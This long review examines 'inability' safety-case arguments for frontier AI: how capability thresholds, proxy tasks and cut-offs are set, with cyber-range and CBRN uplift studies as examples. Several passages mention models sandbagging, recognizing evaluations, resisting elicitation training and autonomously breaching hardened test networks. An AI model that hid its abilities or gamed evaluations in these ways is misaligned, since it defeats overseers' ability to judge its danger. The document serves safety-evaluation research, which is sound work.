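# Shared capability thresholds in arguments that an AI model lacks dangerous capabilities

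## Inability arguments and the evidence behind them

Before a company releases a new general-purpose AI model, it usually checks whether the model could help someone do great damage, for instance by guiding them in making a biological weapon or by breaking into critical computer systems. If the answer is no, the company can make the simplest safety argument, which is that the model could not cause serious harm even with no safeguards in place. Researchers call this an inability argument, and it forms one part of a larger document called the safety case.

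A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Other safety-critical industries, including car making and healthcare, adopted it later. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain that reviewers assume a system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The developer has to state an objective, argue that the system meets it, supply the evidence, and specify the conditions under which the argument holds.

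Buhl and colleagues give a sample objective for an AI system: a chance of less than one in ten million per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. Tests can't measure such a probability directly, so developers use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator considers the risk unacceptable without safeguards. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case must both show that a model is below the thresholds and justify them by explaining why a model below them is safe enough to deploy.

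### The standard argument, step by step

The usual reference for inability arguments is Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. They distinguish inability from three other grounds for calling a model safe: restrictions hold it in check, it reliably behaves well although it could do harm, or a credible AI adviser vouches for it. An inability argument has to work without any of these, even for a model on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. It consists of six claims:

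1. A red team (a group that plays the attacker) has listed the strategies by which users, or the model itself, could bring about the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe, gradable tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. A model that fails them should also be unable to carry out the listed strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, further training aimed at passing them.
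4. Fine-tuning of this sort reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, whatever it learns and however people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies to compete with real attackers and with the model.

One worked example from Clymer and colleagues starts with terrorists who use an AI system to develop a biological weapon. The terrorists' strategy is to ask a chatbot for a detailed recipe. The proxy task is a set of questions about bioweapon development, and the threshold for concern is 50% correct answers. The example is only an illustration, so it would be unfair to criticize the 50% figure. But it shows how many decisions lie between the harm and the score, and that these are judgments rather than measurements. Somebody decided that the terrorists want a written recipe and not, say, help with an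 experiment that keeps failing, that quiz questions can stand in for the recipe, and that 50% is the point at which to worry.

Claims 3 and 4 address a different worry, that a failed test may be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Careful prompting sometimes raises scores a great deal, and an advanced model might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform. So the red team carries out the proxy tasks itself and trains the model on records of that work. If the model still fails, this is strong evidence that it lacks the ability, at least by the method the humans used. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have a different method of reaching the same result, the examples might be too few or too similar, the training run might go badly, and a sufficiently advanced model might be able to resist the training.

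Developers can address the remaining doubt with a margin of safety. They give the model easier versions of the dangerous task and show how far it is from being able to do the dangerous one. This helps, but the margin is measured only in the task's own units. For example, a wide margin on a quiz about pathogens is a margin in quiz marks. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but expect them to scale badly, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

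### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose two parents want to know whether their two-year-old can get out of the garden. They decide the gate is the danger, stand him in front of the latch and watch him fail to open it. He may have been tired, or seen nothing worth reaching on the other side, and tomorrow he may open it easily. That would be a measurement error, a wrong answer to the question being tested. Or he may really be unable to work the latch, but tomorrow he climbs on a flowerpot and goes over the wall. That would be a definition error, where the test addresses the wrong question and even a correct result misjudges the danger. The parents could repeat the latch test all week, with sweets on the far side, and still not find out whether he can get over the wall.

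Psychologists call an ability or quality a construct if it can't be observed directly and must be inferred from test results. The ability to get out of the garden is a construct, and so is the ability to help build a biological weapon. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. The latch test has poor validity as a test of the ability to get out of the garden, although it measures the ability to open latches well.

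For AI models, a definition error can occur because the proxy task poorly represents the ability that the threshold describes, or because the threshold is set so high that a model truly below it is still dangerous. The British AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which works through a template for cyberattacks, covers both. As test results come closer to a threshold, the institute expects growing doubt about whether the tests represent real dangerous abilities and whether a system "could be unsafe even if below these thresholds". The institute also points out that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is making an inability argument, whether or not they write it down.

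Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, draw much the same line in their study of models that might covertly pursue goals of their own. They list four assumptions behind any inability argument that rests on tests:

- The list of harmful capabilities is complete.
- The tests cover the whole list.
- The tasks are realistic enough to predict what the model will do in use.
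- The testers have drawn out something close to the model's best performance.

The last of these concerns measurement error, and the other three concern the definition. Balesni and colleagues say there is no agreed procedure for showing that the list is complete. The six claims of the standard argument divide similarly. Fine-tuning protects against measurement error, while the choice of strategies and proxy tasks depends on the red team's judgment.

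### More legs, and what they might share

In a footnote, Balesni and colleagues observe that developers could in theory base an inability argument on their understanding of a system instead of on testing. Their example, which they call trivial, is that anyone who knows the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, can conclude without testing it that it cannot process audio. They add that arguments from what a system lacks become harder to make as systems grow more autonomous, since such a system might acquire the missing tools without its deployer intending it.

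A leg is one of several lines of evidence and reasoning that support the same claim. The most common leg is behavioral testing, which measures the performance of a model, or of people using it, on set tasks. Researchers can also argue that the model lacks the relevant knowledge because the material was not in its training data. They can search the trained network for internal representations that a dangerous task would need, or argue that the model was trained with too little compute for the ability to be plausible. The architecture may also rule out an ability. For example, GPT-2's architecture cannot handle sound.

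There are good reasons to want more than one kind of evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI developers for tending to call a model safe because they could not find anything wrong with it at release. Aircraft engineers would not accept this, because aircraft safety comes from decisions made throughout development, and test flights are one check among many. Feakins and colleagues also trace a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to its training data, which a test at release does not examine.

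Test results also depend on how the model performs during the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned models, that models may have stronger covert capabilities and may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. Evidence that does not depend on the model's own performance would therefore be valuable. Engineers have a theory of how much confidence additional lines of evidence add, and the amount depends heavily on whether the lines can fail for the same reason.

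In the garden example, the parents could add other evidence that the boy can't open the latch. Nobody has shown him how a latch works, a doctor finds his grip too weak for the spring, few children his age can manage latches, and this one is above his reach. These findings would hold even if he had been tired on the day of the test, so they protect well against measurement error, but they are all about the latch. The claim to examine is that AI inability arguments have the same flaw, because all their evidence takes the definition of "dangerous capability" from the same thresholds and test tasks, so a mistake in that definition would defeat every part of the argument.

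That need not be so. If the boy were an infant who could not yet walk, the parents would have covered the gate, the wall and nearly everything else, without first guessing the route. Clymer and colleagues in fact explain inability with a robber who will not steal a diamond because he is an infant. So it is an open question for each leg whether it resembles the weak grip or the inability to walk. Three questions help to settle it:

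1. Where does the leg's target come from? In other words, who or what determines what the investigators look for?
2. Where does its calibration come from? Investigators usually tune a method on labeled examples or known scores, and somebody had to produce those.
3. Where does its cut-off come from? At some point a quantity becomes too much, and somebody chose that point.

A detector could read a model's internal activity for signs of weapons knowledge. Its builders might take the list of topics from the developer's threat model (the developer's description of who might cause which harm, by what route, with the model's help), train the detector on right and wrong answers to the proxy questions, and set the alarm at the level typical of models that passed the proxy test. Such a detector might well catch a model that sandbags, but if the proxy questions were the wrong ones, it would be wrong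 wherever the test was. The argument about GPT-2 and audio is different because its target follows from the kind of input the model accepts, and there is nothing to calibrate and no cut-off to choose. Real legs will probably fall in between. For example, a leg might borrow its cut-off but have its own target.

### Where inability arguments still apply

By late 2026, part of this reasoning no longer applies to the strongest models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has a High and a Critical threshold. Its previous models had reached only High for cyberattacks when OpenAI announced, based on new test results and expert judgment, that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". In September, OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI explains that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown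 flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

Anthropic likewise no longer relies on inability alone in its argument for its newest flagship. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Everyone can use Fable because it has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations have to apply for Mythos.

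A model's size is a poor guide to whether an inability argument will hold, even though smaller models seem the most likely candidates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a family of three models, and the company treats even Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient, as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. OpenAI could still argue inability for all three in AI self-improvement.

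The argument matters most for open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. A developer cannot monitor or withdraw such a model, so most of the other arguments no longer apply. Claim 5 also becomes much harder to defend, because Clymer and colleagues expect that outsiders could train an open model on data that brings out new abilities. One response is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, although Feakins and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove it completely at the present scale.

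Even the strongest models have not reached some thresholds. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November, as Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological and chemical risk, but only Astra as High for self-improvement. OpenAI can therefore still claim that Sol is below High in self-improvement, that Astra is below Critical in the same category, and that both are below Critical in biology, for which its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate set of evaluations. Arguments about safeguards can also include inability claims. The AI Security Institute notes that a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse still has to show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

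Claims of this kind can weaken within months. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as far from able to replace the company's researchers, and found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. By November, the equivalent claim for Mythos 5.2 was hard to sustain. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), citing an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

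The problem of definition is clearer in biology, where Anthropic has two thresholds. It defines a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In June Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. In the same passage it wrote that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". So a model can be correctly measured as below the threshold and still give serious help to dangerous people. The developer of an open-weight model with the same abilities and threshold would not have the safeguards that Anthropic could fall back on.

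The thresholds also change. The August Risk Report records updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. Evidence tailored to the old wording may need to be reassessed after each change.

Even when a threshold's wording is fixed, it can be hard to say what result would cross it. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in November, 13 of 16 participants in a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what kind of higher number would have led to the opposite conclusion.

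## How a harm is turned into a test score

Nobody can answer Mowshowitz's question about CB-2 without first connecting the threshold to a score. This takes five steps, and each requires a decision:

1. From harm to threat model: which attackers, methods and targets deserve attention?
2. From threat model to capability threshold: how much help for those attackers is too much?
3. From threshold to proxy task: which safe, gradable tasks need the same ability?
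4. From proxy task to cut-off: which score means that the model has reached the threshold?
5. From cut-off to result: who or what takes the test, and how hard do the testers try to bring out the model's best performance?

Later work can't repair an early mistake, since even excellent tasks give misleading results if they concern the wrong attackers. The order also matters for evidence other than testing. A researcher who takes only a list of topics from the threat model relies on the first decision, while one who tunes a detector to match pass marks on the proxy tasks relies on the first four.

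### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through the steps for cyberattacks. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable, which they regard as a value judgment. They don't tie test results to a numerical risk, because doing so would suggest a rigor that nobody can yet achieve. They then break the claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to check. They record the assumptions this depends on as side-claims, and list ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters.

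Goemans and colleagues first divide attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which would use AI in ways nobody has yet seen. Testers can't write exercises for attacks nobody has imagined, so the developer has to monitor the model for novel attacks after release and take it offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues note that the harm might happen too fast for this to work, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it, so this part of the argument has little support for such models.

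For conventional attacks, Goemans and colleagues combine a type of attacker, a method and a target. They advise developers to test at least the combinations that demand the least skill, because a model that can't help with these is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This reasoning is plausible but assumes that models become able to help with easier attacks before harder ones. A model's advice might be too terse for a beginner but still save an expert weeks of work. A developer's list may also have gaps because governments keep some attack methods secret, so they suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities.

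The attacker in the main example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who knows little or nothing about cybersecurity and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The target is critical national infrastructure, for instance a water supply. The developer wants to show that the model cannot uplift this person, so the argument depends heavily on what "uplift" means.

Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state. A model provides uplift if it raises someone to the level of a higher tier. The tier above the technical non-expert is the "Cybersecurity Apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience and the same budget. The model therefore provides uplift to the data analyst, a technical non-expert, only if it makes the analyst as effective as an apprentice.

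This definition is testable but leaves a lot out. Suppose that non-experts with a search engine solve 20% of a set of exercises and apprentices solve 50%. A model that brings the non-experts to 45% more than doubles their success rate but provides no uplift by this definition. A model that lets the analyst attack a hundred targets in the time one used to take also provides no uplift. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the second gap and call for a framework that also counts the scale and frequency of attacks.

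The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a system and find a hidden string of characters, the flag. A computer can grade them, because the player either finds the flag or doesn't. The template has one set of exercises for discovering vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. The argument ultimately rests on a claim that a developer can check directly, for example that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline on the discovery exercises.

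The original claim was about a data analyst attacking a water supply, but the final one is about a model's score on a set of exercises. Two side-claims have to connect them.

One side-claim is that the tasks are adequate, meaning that the model's results on them strongly indicate whether it could help a non-expert find flaws in real infrastructure. They might do so because the tasks resemble the steps of a real attack, or because they predict success in some other way. The other side-claim is that the cut-off is adequate, meaning that it separates levels of performance that matter in practice. To show this, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices would do on the same tasks with only a search engine.

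Goemans and colleagues would prefer to establish this with baseline experiments, in which real people at each level attempt the exercises. However, volunteers may lack the motivation of real attackers and work under different constraints. Asking experts to estimate how well each kind of attacker would do is cheaper, but if the same experts chose the tasks, their estimates are a poor check on whether they chose the right ones.

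This step has two defeaters. A company eager to release a model might choose tasks that the model does badly on, and an overall score might not reflect how separate skills work together in an attack. Outside reviewers could help with both. A further side-claim is that only the selection of the proxy tasks and the cut-offs need checking. Goemans and colleagues assume this without giving evidence.

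Evaluators still have to decide whether to test people who have access to the model or the model itself, with or without human help. Testing the model itself matters because an attacker could build an agent that achieves more than the attacker would by using a chatbot. The choice may affect the result. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier RAND study in which people gained no statistically significant benefit from AI on hacking tasks, but finds that the AI of April 2026 makes hacking abilities much more widely available. The models had also improved between the two studies, so the method of testing explains at most part of the difference.

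Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds to allow for abilities that testers fail to bring out. A nation state, for example, might train the model on a secret collection of software flaws that evaluators don't have. A lower threshold gives some protection against this kind of measurement error. It gives much less against a definition error, because lowering the threshold on vulnerability exercises won't show whether the model can write convincing phishing emails.

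### From "material uplift" to a decision rule

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, this time with hundreds of participants. Seven of the eleven researchers did the work at Amazon, and the team tested a model before its release. They took three requirements from developers' safety frameworks: the users are non-experts, the model helps them produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and it gives expert-level instruction that provides "material" uplift. They turned these requirements into rules called the Threshold Exceedance Criteria.

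Gupta and colleagues defined non-experts by a minimum and maximum level of training. In biology, participants needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, but could not have completed a degree in the life sciences. For nuclear weapons there was no minimum, and the maximum was two courses in nuclear science. Gupta and colleagues argue that people with less than the minimum couldn't act on a model's instructions, and that people with more than the maximum could plan an attack without them. The maximum suits a test of whether a model creates new attackers, but the study can't show whether the model would help a trained biologist do something worse, which is the concern behind Anthropic's CB-2.

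The harm also had to meet a chosen minimum of 100 casualties, except in the nuclear scenario, where the goal was to acquire and smuggle material.

They sorted 527 participants into three groups, each of which wrote attack plans for a scenario:

- A control group planned for one day with a search engine.
- A treatment group planned for one day with the model.
- A crossover group planned for one day with a search engine, then revised its plans with the model on a second day.

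The design separates two kinds of help. Gupta and colleagues measured "generative" uplift, help with writing a plan from scratch, by comparing the treatment group with everyone who had planned without the model. They measured "revisionist" uplift, help with improving an existing plan, by comparing the crossover group's two versions. Because no group revised its plans without the model, some of the improvement between versions could come from four more hours of work.

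At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorist or criminal operations graded each plan without knowing whether the model had contributed. For each stage, they scored accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale and estimated the chance of success. They also estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and cause mass casualties.

Uplift counted as material only if at least one of these measures improved, in both comparisons, by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of its range. The minimum size excludes trivial differences that are statistically significant only because the study is large. On a probability scale, however, 10% of the range is ten percentage points. A model that raised the chance of mass casualties from 3% to 12% would quadruple it and still fall short of the threshold on that measure.

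Gupta and colleagues treated expert-level instruction as a separate criterion. The model met it if experts rated at least 10% of the sampled material as equal to the teaching of an experienced instructor with a PhD. For another criterion, reliability, they compared the estimated chances of success with the record of real plots. The table gives the results, with the reliability cut-offs in brackets.

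| Weapon type | Instruction rated expert-level | Chance of delivery | Chance of mass casualties | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed | No |

The model thus met the criterion for expert-level instruction with all four types of weapon, but gave material uplift with only one. These results come from the same model and exercise, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the difference. The model was dangerous in all four areas if the test is whether it teaches like an expert, but in only one if the test is whether it helps beginners write much better plans than they could with a search engine.

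Gupta and colleagues make material uplift the central criterion, and conclude that there is uplift overall only if the model also meets the other criteria. There is good reason for this, because expert teaching adds little risk if the same material is easy to find by searching. But a one-day planning exercise leaves little room for the help a patient expert could offer over months of failed attempts. The experiment can't determine which reading of the threshold is right.

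The cut-offs affected the results too. Gupta and colleagues chose the 10% cut-off for expert-level instruction after discussions with experts. If they had chosen 20%, biology would have fallen just below it.

Gupta and colleagues' reliability cut-offs have a firmer basis, but still involve some odd comparisons. Of 387 chemical plots in a historical database, 214 led to the use of an agent, which gives the cut-off of 55%. Only 3 of 42 radiological plots led to use, so the radiological cut-off is 7%. The radiological plans exceeded it with 23%, which would have been below the chemical and biological cut-offs. No radiological plot had caused 100 casualties, so they based the 2% cut-off for mass casualties on a single case with 50.

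The method of combining the experts' estimates could also decide a result. For biological plans, the technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while the operational experts put it at 19.6%. The study's rules use the lower figure, which is below the 4% cut-off. This rule is defensible because a plot can fail through either bad science or bad logistics. But both groups estimated the whole plan's chance of success, and a simple average of their figures would have been far above the cut-off.

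After the study, Amazon trained the model against the radiological uplift and updated its content filters. In a retest with the same criteria, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is useful evidence that the fix worked as intended, but it wouldn't show a mistake in the criteria, because the original test, the fix and the retest all relied on them.

### How developers word their thresholds

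Developers' thresholds differ first in whom or what they concern. Anthropic's CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training, its CB-2 concerns the work of rare experts, and OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold mostly concerns what a model can do without human help. An experiment with beginners could provide evidence about CB-1 but would provide little about the other two. In a comparison of somewhat older texts, Gupta and colleagues found that only Amazon's threshold specified that a model must help people produce and deploy such weapons "reliably".

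*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds. The paper's example of vague wording is "meaningful uplift", which developers use without explaining how much uplift is meaningful. The paper also criticizes Google DeepMind for linking its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms. The company described its levels for misaligned models as exploratory and attached no criteria for acceptable risk to them.

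Some developers give numbers for the harm. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figures for misuse were more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. An attack that killed 300 people and did little other damage would therefore meet xAI's criteria but not OpenAI's. No developer said how likely such an event could be before the risk became unacceptable, or documented a process for setting that limit.

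OpenAI had a numerical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model would reach it by helping produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, if that pace lasted for several months. The threshold measures the pace of actual research, so it needs no proxy task, but a company would need months of results to confirm that a model had reached it.

Stelling and colleagues judged only what the companies had written down. Goemans and colleagues defended qualitative thresholds as the most honest choice given the state of the science. A fixed test score would also go out of date quickly. But if a threshold contains no number, the people who choose the tasks and cut-offs have to supply one, so in practice they decide what the threshold means.

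A proxy task can become part of the definition of a dangerous capability, as an example from Meta shows. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta was one of only two developers to publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. In one of its scenarios, an AI system attacks a large, well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. Meta's example of an ability that would enable this is reliably solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level. Researchers who took their target from this description could search a model's training data or internal activity for capture-the-flag skill, but their evidence would then depend on the same proxy as the test.

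### Harder test networks

The tests behind a threshold can change quickly even if its wording doesn't. The AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its capture-the-flag tasks as technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner or expert, labels that match tiers in the template. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. An apprentice-level cut-off can't distinguish between models this strong.

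AISI also pointed out that such tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attack requires dozens of connected steps. So it had built a cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks, called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

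The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also warned that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models. It later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's ranges, including one focused on industrial control systems that the earlier version had failed to complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish a complex company simulation, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

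By December the standard was much higher. The target in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

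In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) describes the network as belonging to a fictional research company, with separate areas for corporate, management and research systems. The models were told only to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they devised new techniques to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called it speculative whether future systems would produce novel attacks. Now that models do original security research during a test, it is harder to justify leaving such attacks to monitoring after release.

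In April, a developer could have cited failure on The Last Ones as evidence that a model couldn't take over a company network. By December, a developer could support the same claim with failure on Zero Energy, a harder range, but that is far weaker evidence of safety. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, yet OpenAI already treated it as High in cybersecurity. The two ranges are also relevant to different thresholds. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model to be able to break into "hardened" systems. The Last Ones is little help in judging that ability, and Zero Energy comes much closer to testing it.

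Even so, the builders of Zero Energy had to decide what "hardened" meant. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to an attack. Its software lacked the latest updates, and AISI had switched off some Windows security features that didn't work well in the simulation. A faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than intended. Unlike most organizations' networks, the range had no cloud services or real users. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the results don't directly answer the template's question about the data analyst.

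The same model's results were less uniform on FrontierCyber, a suite in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17% at the first three levels and also none at Elite. Both models did slightly better on Hard than on Medium. Chance may explain these small gaps, but they are a reason to doubt that difficulty labels rank tasks correctly for AI models. If the threshold were set at Elite, GPT-6 Astra would fall below it, even though it compromised Zero Energy in every completed run and OpenAI released it as Critical.

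## How well test-defined uplift predicts uplift in practice

The choice of test would matter little if every reasonable test gave roughly the same answer. Researchers can check this by comparing uplift on a proxy task with uplift on something closer to the real harm. Nobody can extend the comparison to an actual weapon, but two biology teams have produced results that allow a partial comparison. One measured how much AI models helped novices at a computer, and the other measured how much models of about the same age helped novices working with harmless materials in a physical laboratory.

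*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) draws on hundreds of papers, mostly to examine how far biosecurity tests are from estimating real-world risk. Even tests that take place entirely on paper can give different results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists uplift ratios from earlier experiments, which are people's performance with a model divided by their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in another, although participants in both drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons. In a third trial, about reconstructing a virus, it was 1.32. The paper lists no sample sizes for these trials, so chance may explain the differences.

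### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Most of the researchers came from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio.

Ten of the participants had backgrounds such as English, psychology or film, and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each typically completed one long coding task, either with models or without. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half to 13 hours. Participants with access to models could compare answers from several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

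Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is almost certainly an odds ratio rather than a ratio of accuracies, because they label the interval that way and the arithmetic fits. Novices without models were right about 5% of the time, so their odds of a correct answer (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) were 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%, and Zhang and colleagues report "over 17%". A 4.16-fold rise in accuracy would have given almost 21%.

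Assuming a baseline accuracy of 5%, novices with models were about 3.5 times as accurate as novices without them (interval about 2.4 to 5.3). This is a large effect, though the novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, the comparison is biased in the novices' favor because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half.

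The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while models alone reached 49.2%. A developer who judged the danger by the novices' score would have underestimated the models' ability by about half. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants found some of these questions posted in full online, which may have raised the human scores.

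Only one set of tasks showed no gain, and it had the longest time limit. Novices scored 58.2% on it without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that chance could explain. A mistake in the instructions also makes these scores harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models didn't help because every participant received the key scientific paper at the start, which left less for a model to find. If they are right, one document was enough to remove the uplift, and a developer could get a low uplift figure for an equally capable model by giving the comparison group unusually good resources.

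### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest and longest trial of whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, led the trial and recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to both models and the internet, and 76 to have access to only the internet. Staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

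The available models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They ran without the classifiers that usually screen for dangerous requests, which makes the trial more useful for an inability argument.

Participants attempted five tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. The main measure was the share of participants who completed a core sequence of three tasks. The table compares this share with other measures from the same trial.

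| Measure | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the task with the clearest gain | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Estimate for a typical task, pooled from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The models made no detectable difference on the main measure, but only four people completed the sequence with models and five without. The P value was 0.759, which means that if models had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to them about three times in four. The result is no evidence of uplift and only weak evidence against it.

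The trial had low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. So few people in either group succeeded that, by their later calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even for an odds ratio of 3, the power was only 73%.

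Outside experts had also been too optimistic about the novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts for the core sequence were 12% without models and 27% with them. This is a reason to worry about cut-offs based on expert estimates.

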